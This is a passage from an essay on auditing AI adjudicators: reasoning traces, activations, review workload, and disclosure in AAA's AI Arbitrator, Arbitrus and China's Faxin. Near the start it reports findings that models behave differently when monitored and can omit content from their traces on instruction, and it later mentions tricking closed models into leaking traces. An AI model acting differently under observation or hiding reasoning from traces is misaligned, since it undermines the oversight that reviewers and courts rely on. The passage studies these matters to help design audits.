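There is much less evidence on whether a model writes differently merely because its instructions mention an audience. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 findings, says that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. That finding concerns monitoring in safety tests, not publication, so it does not show that a public trace would be less faithful.

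The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. An operator's instructions could therefore make a trace less complete, so a reviewer needs to see the instructions as well as the trace.

In both Young's experiment and OpenAI's follow-up questions, the text meant for a user disclosed less than the trace behind it. Developers train models to write answers that users like, and they mostly leave traces alone. If publication led developers to treat traces as another text for the public, the traces might come to disclose as little as the answers do.

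A court could measure how announcing that traces will be public affects their faithfulness by adding hints to the cases in the test suggested earlier, which runs the same cases with and without the notice. If the hints changed the rulings equally often in both conditions, but the AI acknowledged them in its traces less often with the notice, the notice would have made the traces less faithful. The test would not show the effects of later training, which could take years to appear.

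### What activations can add

Traces may also become less informative because models need them less. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no steps when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Times for mathematics problems do not translate directly to legal ones, but the glance case needs only one definition and one fact, so a strong model could probably decide it with an empty trace.

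An auditor could still examine the activations the computation leaves. Finding the order of the filings in them would not be enough, because the model has to track which document came first to read the file. The auditor would have to change that part of the activations and see whether the ruling changed, much as Anthropic's researchers changed a model's rhyme by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in its activations. Even then, the change might disturb other parts of the computation, so the auditor would need to repeat it on cases where order should not matter and confirm that those rulings stayed the same.

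Researchers cannot yet reliably determine from a model's internal activity what produced a whole legal decision. Henselmans and colleagues write that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can trace some causal links in smaller models but cannot confirm that a verdict rests on the considerations that ought to matter. Even with the English translations of activations described earlier, auditors usually failed to find a model's hidden motive. For now, auditors can use activations to help decide what to test next, but not to certify that the definition in the constitution decided the case.

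OpenAI regards reading traces and reading activations as complementary, and suggests using its tests to compare them. A court could do this by planting hints in a set of cases, then giving one group of auditors the traces and another group the traces plus tools for reading activations. If the second group found no more hints than the first, the court would have little reason to pay for the tools.

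Publishing a model's activations would not by itself help anyone understand them. A model with 60 layers that computes 8,000 numbers in each would produce 480,000 numbers per token, or 9.6 billion for a case of 20,000 tokens. Anyone could download the file, but only a few specialists could analyze it, and they might disagree about what they found.

The court may not need to publish a file of the model's activations. Anyone with the weights and the exact text of the case, including the trace, can run the text through the model again and recover the activations, apart from tiny variations between machines. If the court keeps the weights, the text and the software, auditors can re-examine old cases when their methods improve, as laboratories re-examined stored evidence once DNA testing became available.

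## Whether reviewers can use a full record

A court can store a full record cheaply, but the record helps correct errors only if reviewers find them. Reviewers have limited time, and in several experiments people who saw more of a system's workings were no better at catching its mistakes.

### How long the reading takes

Suppose an AI adjudicator writes a trace of 100,000 tokens in every case. That is about 75,000 words, which takes five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading every trace from a court that issues 10,000 rulings a year would take 50,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 30 people.

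The activations take up much more space. For a model with 100 layers and 16,000 numbers per layer, the activations from one such trace fill about 320 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and those from a year of rulings would fill ten thousand times as much.

Real traces can be far shorter. Raina and colleagues recorded how many tokens GPT-5.4 used for hidden reasoning in 22 human rights cases, and the average varied with the prompt. The table converts their counts into reading time at the same speed.

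| Trace | Tokens per case | Reading time per case | Reading time for 10,000 rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100,000 | 5 hours | 50,000 hours |
| GPT-5.4, prompt that produced the most reasoning | 3,550 | 11 minutes | 1,800 hours |
| GPT-5.4, prompt that produced the least reasoning | 1,709 | 5 minutes | 850 hours |

One person could read a year's worth of traces that short. But the model in this experiment received facts that the human rights court had already sorted and summarised, about 5,000 words per case, and considered only one article of the Convention. An AI adjudicator would have to work through the parties' own filings and decide which facts to believe. Repeated runs would also add to the reading time, since a hundred runs of 3,550 tokens each would take nearly 18 hours to read.

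Reviewers also have to read the case file to tell whether a trace misreports a filing. Busy courts already struggle to review files carefully. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor by default, usually because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file of some 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Courts this busy are unlikely to spend five hours on a trace.

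### What a sample can find

Auditors can read a random sample instead. If a share *r* of rulings lack fidelity, and a reader who opens the record of such a ruling notices the problem with probability *d*, the chance that *n* readings uncover at least one is

1 − (1 − *rd*)ⁿ.

If 1% of rulings lack fidelity and readers always notice, 299 full readings give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If readers notice only half the time, the same chance requires 598 readings. At five hours per reading, the total is about 1,500 hours in the first case and 3,000 in the second, which one or two people could manage in a year.

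Sampling is therefore feasible, but it does little for most of the people who received a wrong ruling. If 1% of 10,000 rulings are wrong, reviewers who catch every error in a random sample of 299 would find about three of the 100 wrong rulings. A sample is more useful for estimating the system's error rate, but the court also has to know how many errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers who catch every error find none in 299 records, the court can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If reviewers miss half the errors, the same result shows only that the rate is probably below 2%.

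The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides about 100,000 benefits disputes a year, has sampled its own work for decades. Its quality office checks about 300 randomly chosen draft decisions a month, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The office's attorneys look only for errors that the Board considers "undebatable", and the judge responsible for the draft can ignore their advice. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, disputes the 94% accuracy rate that the Board reported for 2018. Over three recent years, the court above the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Part of the gap between the two figures arises because veterans choose which decisions to appeal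 and the Board's reviewers pass over any error that is open to debate.

The sampling also failed to improve the decisions. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, when the Board randomly sent 5% to 10% of drafts for review. Because selection was random, they could compare similar cases with and without a review, and they found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They blame the programme's design, which required the office both to correct errors and to report high accuracy, even though each error it found lowered the accuracy it reported. The operator of an AI adjudicator would have the same conflict if it audited itself, so outside auditors should choose the sample and decide what counts as an error.

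### What people notice when they see the working

The sampling calculation depends heavily on *d*, the chance that a reader notices a problem. In one experiment, which predates today's language models, showing people more of a system's working lowered this chance. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports that 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with help from a simple formula. Some saw only the formula's predictions, while others also saw how it added up amounts for floor area, bathrooms and so on. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

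The researchers suspected information overload. When they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better in a version where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model. A reviewer of an AI ruling might also benefit from reading the filings and the governing text, and reaching a view, before opening the trace.

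More recent experiments use reasoning traces themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could not easily solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

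| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The trace made people more likely to accept right answers, but they accepted wrong answers equally often with and without it, and catching wrong answers matters most to an auditor. Palod and colleagues' figures therefore don't really support their warning that traces create false trust. Arguments on both sides produced the best result for wrong answers, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could be chance.

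Some separate evidence supports showing both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people decided which legal provision a piece of online content broke. They were more accurate, and coped better with the AI's errors, when the AI set out evidence for and against the possible answers than when it gave a conventional explanation. However, they still removed too much content when the AI applied the rules too broadly.

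A fluent explanation can also make people follow an AI more often without helping them judge when they should. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations led them to follow the AI's predictions more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not change. Explanations can still help with a narrower problem, such as bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. Showing them how the AI was biased made their decisions fairer but did not significantly reduce their tendency to follow it uncritically.

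The best evidence in favour of disclosure comes from a task closer to law. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer still answered correctly in 27.5% of cases. When the AI's explanation was shown too, this rose to 47.5%, and people also accepted more of the AI's correct answers. The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles.

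This is probably because a question of this kind contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise reported catching errors when an explanation did not match the evidence beside it. In the intercepted-glance case, a reader could catch the invented rule about lasting copies this way, but not the unmentioned influence of the filing order. Even on the admission test, people with explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

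### Long traces and false alarms

People can be very good at finding a mistake in a short, plain trace. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) inserted single errors into traces from GPT-5 and showed them in various formats to 50 people recruited through university classes. With step-by-step reasoning, people found 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound traces. When the model wrote out a plan first, they found 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19.2% of sound traces. Yet more people chose the plan format as their favourite than the step-by-step one, so a court should test formats on reviewers rather than ask which they like.

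Those traces averaged about four steps, and each faulty one contained a single deliberate error. I would not expect readers to do as well with 75,000 words. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found raw traces from DeepSeek R1 harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations of the same traces. Some readers may also skim. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) missed an attention test placed inside the AI's explanations, although the researchers concede they had hidden it too well.

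False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose auditors read 299 records, three of them from wrong rulings, and do as well as people did with the plain four-step traces. They would probably find all three, but they would also raise about 23 false alarms among the other 296. Somebody would then have to examine 26 suspected errors to identify the three real ones. At the plan format's false-alarm rate, the auditors would raise about 57 false alarms.

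### Parties buried in documents

Criminal courts have had to decide whether prosecutors disclosing too much material can be as bad as their disclosing too little. After the energy company Enron collapsed, prosecutors opened their files to the executives they had charged. In *United States v. Causey*, the defendants complained that they would have to review more than 80 million pages and that the government was "burying them in paper". Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, made a similar complaint on appeal, by which time the file had grown to several hundred million pages.

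In *United States v. Skilling*, the appeal court, in an opinion by Judge Prado (2009), rejected the argument that the sheer volume of the prosecutors' file had breached their duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence. The judges found little case law on the question, according to *mass document dump and prosecutors* (2011), a post on a tax-crimes blog that quotes the opinion. They thought it important that the file was electronic, indexed and searchable, and that prosecutors had pointed out particularly relevant documents.

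England has considered giving defendants all of the prosecution's unfiltered data, an approach lawyers call "keys to the warehouse". The barrister Jonathan Fisher reviewed the disclosure rules for the government and published his conclusions in March 2025. *Disclosure in the digital age*, by Swift, Kelly and Bhadelia, reports that he rejected the idea. Their law firm, Peters & Peters, gives unfairness and inefficiency as the reasons in its summary of the same title. The average case at the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, involves about five million documents, according to Fisher's preliminary findings, reported in City AM's *SFO cases tower the Shard*.

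Leaving prosecutors to sort the documents has not worked well either. The barrister Christopher Coltart writes in the Law Gazette that the growth of digital material has led prosecutors to overlook important items and has caused cases to collapse. In an AI court, the operator would be a poor choice to sort the record alone, because it could leave out the passage that reveals its system's mistake. *Skilling* is a better model, since the defendants received everything, with an index and some guidance. But they faced long prison sentences and had lawyers to do the searching. Someone disputing a small bill before an AI adjudicator would have neither the motive nor the money to search on that scale.

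### What losing parties can find

The burden looks lighter when each losing party reads only the record of its own case. That party needs five hours, has a strong reason to spend them, and already knows the facts. The veterans' appeals suggest that losing parties, or their lawyers, are good at identifying decisions that will not survive scrutiny. Their reading would do little to correct errors in their favour, so a court would still need random audits.

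Many losing parties would need help to understand a full record. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of how people make sense of court judgments, 26 of 34 respondents said they had consulted lawyers or knowledgeable acquaintances. Readers had trouble working out how the facts, evidence and reasoning in published judgments fitted together, and a raw trace full of abandoned attempts would probably be harder to follow. Losing parties also want to find a flaw whether or not there is one, so their complaints would include many false alarms.

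Keyword search makes a long trace more manageable. If the woman who sent the glance lost because the system required a lasting copy, her lawyer could search for "copy" and find where that requirement entered the reasoning. But the lawyer would have to know what to search for, and no search can find an influence that is missing from the trace. The results would also need careful reading, because a consideration can appear in the trace without affecting the decision.

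### Letting another model read the record

A second AI model can read 100,000 tokens far faster than a person and show reviewers where to look. Worledge and colleagues built such an assistant for the debt cases in Los Angeles. For each legal requirement, a language model picks out relevant quotations from the file. Software then searches for each quotation in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model uses the remaining quotations to recommend whether to treat the requirement as met, with links to the highlighted passages.

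They tested it on 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant decided individual requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They rejected 82% of the fatally defective cases, compared with 73% for students working alone, but each group reviewed only 11 such cases, so the difference is one case. The drop in false alarms is based on many more cases. Students working alone wrongly found a fatal defect in 18% of sound cases, compared with 9% for students with the assistant. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unassisted students had avoided.

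The assistant compared the file with the law and didn't need anyone's reasoning trace. A court that mainly wants to check fidelity could likewise have a reading model compare the filings with the governing text, and turn to the trace only when something looks wrong.

A reading model probably helps reviewers more by pointing to passages than by replacing them with a summary. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut the time needed to review legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. In the experiment with exam problems, people who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 61.7% of answers correctly with the full trace and 51.8% with a summary. Henselmans and colleagues also cite research showing that the summaries developers supply in place of hidden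 traces can misrepresent the reasoning. To check a summary, a reader has to read the whole trace, whereas a quotation can be checked against the original in seconds.

Somebody also has to check the reading model, and agreement among several models is not enough. Raina and colleagues asked three models from different developers to grade GPT-5.4's legal assessments, which three law students also graded. On how thoroughly the assessments covered each legal step, the models agreed with one another much more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match). This may be partly because the students gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to match. Still, the models may share a way of grading that has little to do with what lawyers value. Henselmans and colleagues had people settle only the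 cases in which two model judges disagreed, which would not catch an error that both judges made.

Checking by hand for errors the reading model missed could take much longer than reading the records it flagged. Suppose the model flags 90% of wrong rulings and 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 10,000 rulings were wrong, it would flag 585, and people could read those records in about 2,900 hours, at about five hours each. The ten wrong rulings it missed would be among the other 9,415. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, people who never overlook an error would have to read about 2,400 of the unflagged records, which would take 12,000 hours.

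Auditors could test the model with less effort by planting known errors in copies of old records and counting how many it flags. They should do the same with human readers, whose detection rate is just as uncertain. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because a model that flags every misquoted article may still miss a subtle misreading of one. Rulings overturned on appeal would supply realistic examples, although they would again leave out the errors that nobody had a reason to appeal.

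## What AI adjudication systems and rules disclose today

Reviewers can examine a full record only if someone keeps one and gives them access. Two American organisations offer AI arbitration, in which the parties to a private dispute agree to accept a decision instead of going to court. In Chinese courts, judges decide the cases, but software compares their draft rulings with past ones.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

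The American Arbitration Association (AAA) calls its system the AI Arbitrator, although a human signs every award. It handles two-party disputes that can be decided from documents, without live witnesses. It began with construction cases and now also takes commercial ones. Both parties must agree to use it.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500. The two sides then take turns uploading arguments and evidence, with ten working days for each round. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster to check its work. It drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft. The signed award is due five working days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

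Before drafting the award, the AI also writes an analysis of the key issues for the human arbitrator. *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's page advertising the service, says that the parties see neither this analysis nor the draft. The page also describes the platform as "not a black box", which is true of the summaries, since each side can use them to check that the AI has understood its filings. In the glance case, the woman's lawyer could correct a summary that described the image as posted to the public. But if the AI invented a rule about lasting copies in its analysis, her side would learn of it only if the rule appeared in the signed award.

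The rules do not mention any log of the AI's work. A party can pay for copies of documents stored on the platform, but the association decides which are privileged or confidential. The parties also promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses, which gives the arbitrator and staff much the same protection that judges have under *Morgan*.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) makes broader claims in public. According to the AAA, its then president, Bridget McCormack, argued in December 2025 that AI systems can be built to show their work in ways that humans cannot. In *AI Arbitrator*, a February 2026 post on oversight, the AAA promises that it, its arbitrators and the parties can all understand and evaluate the system's outputs. The AAA and its arbitrators may well be able to, but the parties can evaluate only the outputs they receive.

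The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that an internal committee oversees the model's outputs and that the human arbitrator is responsible for catching errors. The committee has a conflict of interest like that of the quality office at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, because the association is judging a service it sells. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know, in each case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The association could publish the total number of decisions confirmed and overturned without revealing anything confidential. If arbitrators almost never changed a draft, either the drafts are very good or the arbitrators trust them too much. Planting errors in some test drafts would help to show which explanation is right.

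The system has little track record so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The association now cites "early results" on its page that show cases being resolved 20% to 25% faster, but it gave the same figure for "early testing" in October 2025, before the launch.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision to help it plan. A party can therefore read a simulated decision about its own dispute, but not the draft award in the real arbitration.

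### Arbitrus

Arbitrus, from the startup Fortuna Arbitration, leaves more of the decision to the machine. It was due to launch in February 2025 at a tenth of the usual cost of arbitration, according to LawNext (2025). According to *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, an article by its founders and a co-author (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), the two sides file briefs, exchange evidence and answer the system's questions in writing. Software turns the case into a set of features, and several classifiers (models that sort inputs into fixed categories) vote for a win for the claimant, a win for the respondent, a partial result, or dismissal or another result. More accurate classifiers get more weight.

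Suppose a classifier with a weight of 0.9 favours the claimant, while two others, with weights of 0.8 and 0.7, favour the respondent. The respondent wins by 1.5 to 0.9. Language models then look for similar cases and write an opinion explaining why the respondent should win.

The opinion therefore justifies a result that other models have already produced. Jerome Frank suspected that human judges also decide first and justify afterward, but this system was designed to work that way. The opinion may still apply the law correctly, but it is not a reliable account of what decided the case. Publishing the language model's reasoning trace would not fix this, because the trace would show how the model built its argument, not why the classifiers voted as they did. A reviewer would need the features, the votes and the weights, and a way to change a fact and rerun the vote.

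The company tested the system on 100 AI-written disputes. Human graders found no invented facts or authorities, no unanswered questions and two poorly supported sources. These results reflect the quality of the opinions, but an opinion could pass all three checks and still favor the wrong side.

No human has to approve an Arbitrus ruling. Fortuna Arbitration's rules (2025) allow staff to review the system's work before it is released, but do not require them to. Gandall and colleagues expected people to check a new client's first few cases and then stop. They also thought the limited right of appeal to a human could eventually disappear. By accepting the rules, parties give up the right to argue that using AI to decide their case was unconscionable or in bad faith. The company may also train its models on their anonymised data unless they pay an extra fee.

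Fortuna sells something close to the results of repeated runs, but only before a case begins. Either party can buy a prediction of how Arbitrus is likely to rule, such as an 80% chance of winning, without having to tell the other side. A company with many similar disputes could buy enough predictions to learn what the system favours, while a customer in a single dispute would have little to compare. Because the predictions are sold privately and in advance, they mostly help people choose their cases and arguments. If the court instead gave both sides the same figures after the ruling, they could check how stable the ruling was.

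### Software that watches Chinese judges

China's Supreme People's Court backs a national platform called Faxin 2.0, which works inside the courts' case-handling software. According to *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026), when a judge drafts a civil judgment, Faxin shows the judge similar cases and the range of damages awarded in them. If the judge proposes an amount outside that range, the system issues a warning, records it under the judge's account and sends the case to a superior for review. It also records every search the judge makes and every recommendation the judge accepts or rejects.

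The parties receive the judgment and its ordinary reasons. They do not see the suggested range, the warning or any changes that followed the internal review, and they cannot challenge how the software identified similar cases. A related system in Shanghai checks evidence in criminal cases for gaps, and only supervisors see its thresholds and alerts.

The example of Faxin suggests that a log can encourage conformity even if the public never sees it. Chinese courts evaluate judges partly on how often higher courts reverse them and how consistently they follow higher-court guidance. Lim and Akdemir argue that following the software may therefore be a sensible career choice, though they do not measure how often judges follow it for this reason. A sealed audit of an AI adjudicator could also encourage conformity if the auditors treated every departure from past rulings as an error and the developer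 trained the next model to avoid such findings.

| | AAA's AI Arbitrator | Arbitrus | Faxin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | A human, starting from the AI's draft | A weighted vote of classifiers | A judge, with warnings from the software |
| What the parties receive | Summaries to check, then the signed award | Procedural rulings and a final opinion | The judgment |
| Known records of the process | The AI's issue analysis and draft award | Procedural rulings, and grades from human reviewers | Searches, warnings and the judge's responses |
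| Who checks the process | The human arbitrator and an internal committee | Company staff, if the company chooses | Court supervisors |
| Must a human approve the result? | Yes | No | Yes |

### Transparency for parties and for supervisors

Faxin is highly transparent to court presidents but almost opaque to litigants. Lim and Akdemir use this example to argue that international agreement on "transparency" is partly an illusion. They write that in China the word means making judges' work visible to their supervisors, while in the United States, Britain and Australia it means giving the parties reasons and enough information to challenge a decision.

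Lim and Akdemir describe how American courts treat COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its makers refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court still let judges consider the score at sentencing, partly because statistical studies supported the program's accuracy. Courts have treated software that analyses DNA evidence in much the same way. A defendant in these cases can learn how often the software is right in general, but not how it reached the result in his own case.

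An accuracy figure is more useful for deciding whether to buy a system than for contesting a ruling. If an AI adjudicator is right 95% of the time, a losing party still needs a way to show that her case was among the 5% it got wrong. The AAA refers to systems that "invite scrutiny" but doesn't specify who can scrutinise what.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Systems that do similar work in arbitration can also fall into this class. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires their users to keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short for a court, because an appeal can easily take longer. Authorities can ask for logs, but the Act gives the parties no general right to read them. It also does not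 require logs to contain reasoning traces or discarded drafts.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions that affect them and of the main elements of the decision. A court could probably satisfy this with well-written reasons and a paragraph about how it used the system. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Under the proposal, the rules for the category that includes courts would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

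Court guidelines mostly require either disclosure that someone used AI or a policy on its use. Lim and Akdemir cite a 2025 California rule that requires courts using generative AI to adopt transparent policies. They also cite 2025 principles from Canada's Federal Court that allow outside audits of AI-assisted data processing. The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires disclosure when AI helps prepare evidence or expert reports, while Victoria has no such mandatory rule. The Canadian provision comes closest to letting an outsider examine a court's own system.

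In April 2026, a Quebec court relied on published reasons alone to set aside an arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning, and the court held that AI may assist an arbitrator but must not drive the decision. An award might survive if the arbitrator used AI only in a minor way, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

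Anyone with a legal database could have found those errors. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, an article for the legal news service Law360, Simson (2026) asks how a party could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes. An arbitrator who signs a competent AI draft unread leaves nothing suspicious in the award. To detect this, the party would need the draft, the changes the arbitrator made and perhaps the time between opening the file and signing it. Parties to the AAA's process agree in advance that an AI will make a preliminary decision, but the AAA does not show them the draft, so they have no easy way to find out how much their human arbitrator contributed.

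### Buying a model from a supplier

An operator can disclose a model's reasoning trace only if it receives the trace. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that models with downloadable weights reveal their traces, which can be long and confusing, while closed models usually hide them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, return at most a summary. People have tricked closed models into leaking their traces, but a court could hardly base its record on that.

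The AAA's system runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an extract from an article in The Verge. The association probably does not have the raw traces of its own cases, unless it uses one of OpenAI's open-weight models or has a special agreement. Without those traces, its claim that AI can be auditable would depend on drafts, summaries and repeated runs.

A court that wants traces therefore has to arrange access to them before it buys a system. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would also let it keep the same version and recompute activations later. If it prefers a closed model, the contract should require the supplier to give the court's auditors the raw traces and to keep the exact version available for as long as parties can appeal. Otherwise the supplier could withdraw the model, and the court could not rerun old cases. Arbitrus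 has used several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and its makers may switch between them as prices change, so two similar disputes may go to different models.

Even with an open-weight model, the court has to save the text as the model received it. Ronacher found that, at the highest effort setting, one program for running DeepSeek's models adds a paragraph to the instructions, telling the model to test its logic thoroughly. If the court stored only the instructions its staff had written, a reviewer would be missing part of the input.

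### Outside evaluators

AI developers already let some outsiders examine their models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested pre-release models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, has tested OpenAI's.

A developer could give evaluators much the same access as its own staff. Its contract with them could let them publish findings without the developer's approval, while allowing the developer to redact confidential details.

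An arrangement like this would resemble a sealed audit that would let outsiders inspect a model without making the developer's commercial secrets public. But such evaluators examine models, not rulings in individual cases, and they need the developer's permission. A court would need auditors whom neither the operator nor the supplier could dismiss. It should also let a judge see any redacted passage, since the flaw that decided a case might be in the part the supplier considers confidential.

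### The missing comparison

None of these systems shows whether disclosure improves rulings, because none has run under two disclosure rules with everything else the same. Comparing the AAA's system with Faxin would not help, since they also differ in their law, their users and the power of the human who decides. Arbitrus publishes a test of its opinions, but no test of how well outsiders can find its mistakes.

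The AAA could test whether disclosure to the parties affects the number of errors in awards, without publishing anything. With the parties' consent, it could randomly choose half of its cases and show both sides the AI's issue analysis and draft award before the human arbitrator signs. Independent lawyers who did not know which cases involved disclosure could then count the errors in the signed awards. The association could also measure the extra time and the number of mistaken objections. To find out whether disclosure changes the AI's drafts, it would have to tell the AI in some cases that the parties will read its work, and keep monitoring the drafts as the developer trains new models.
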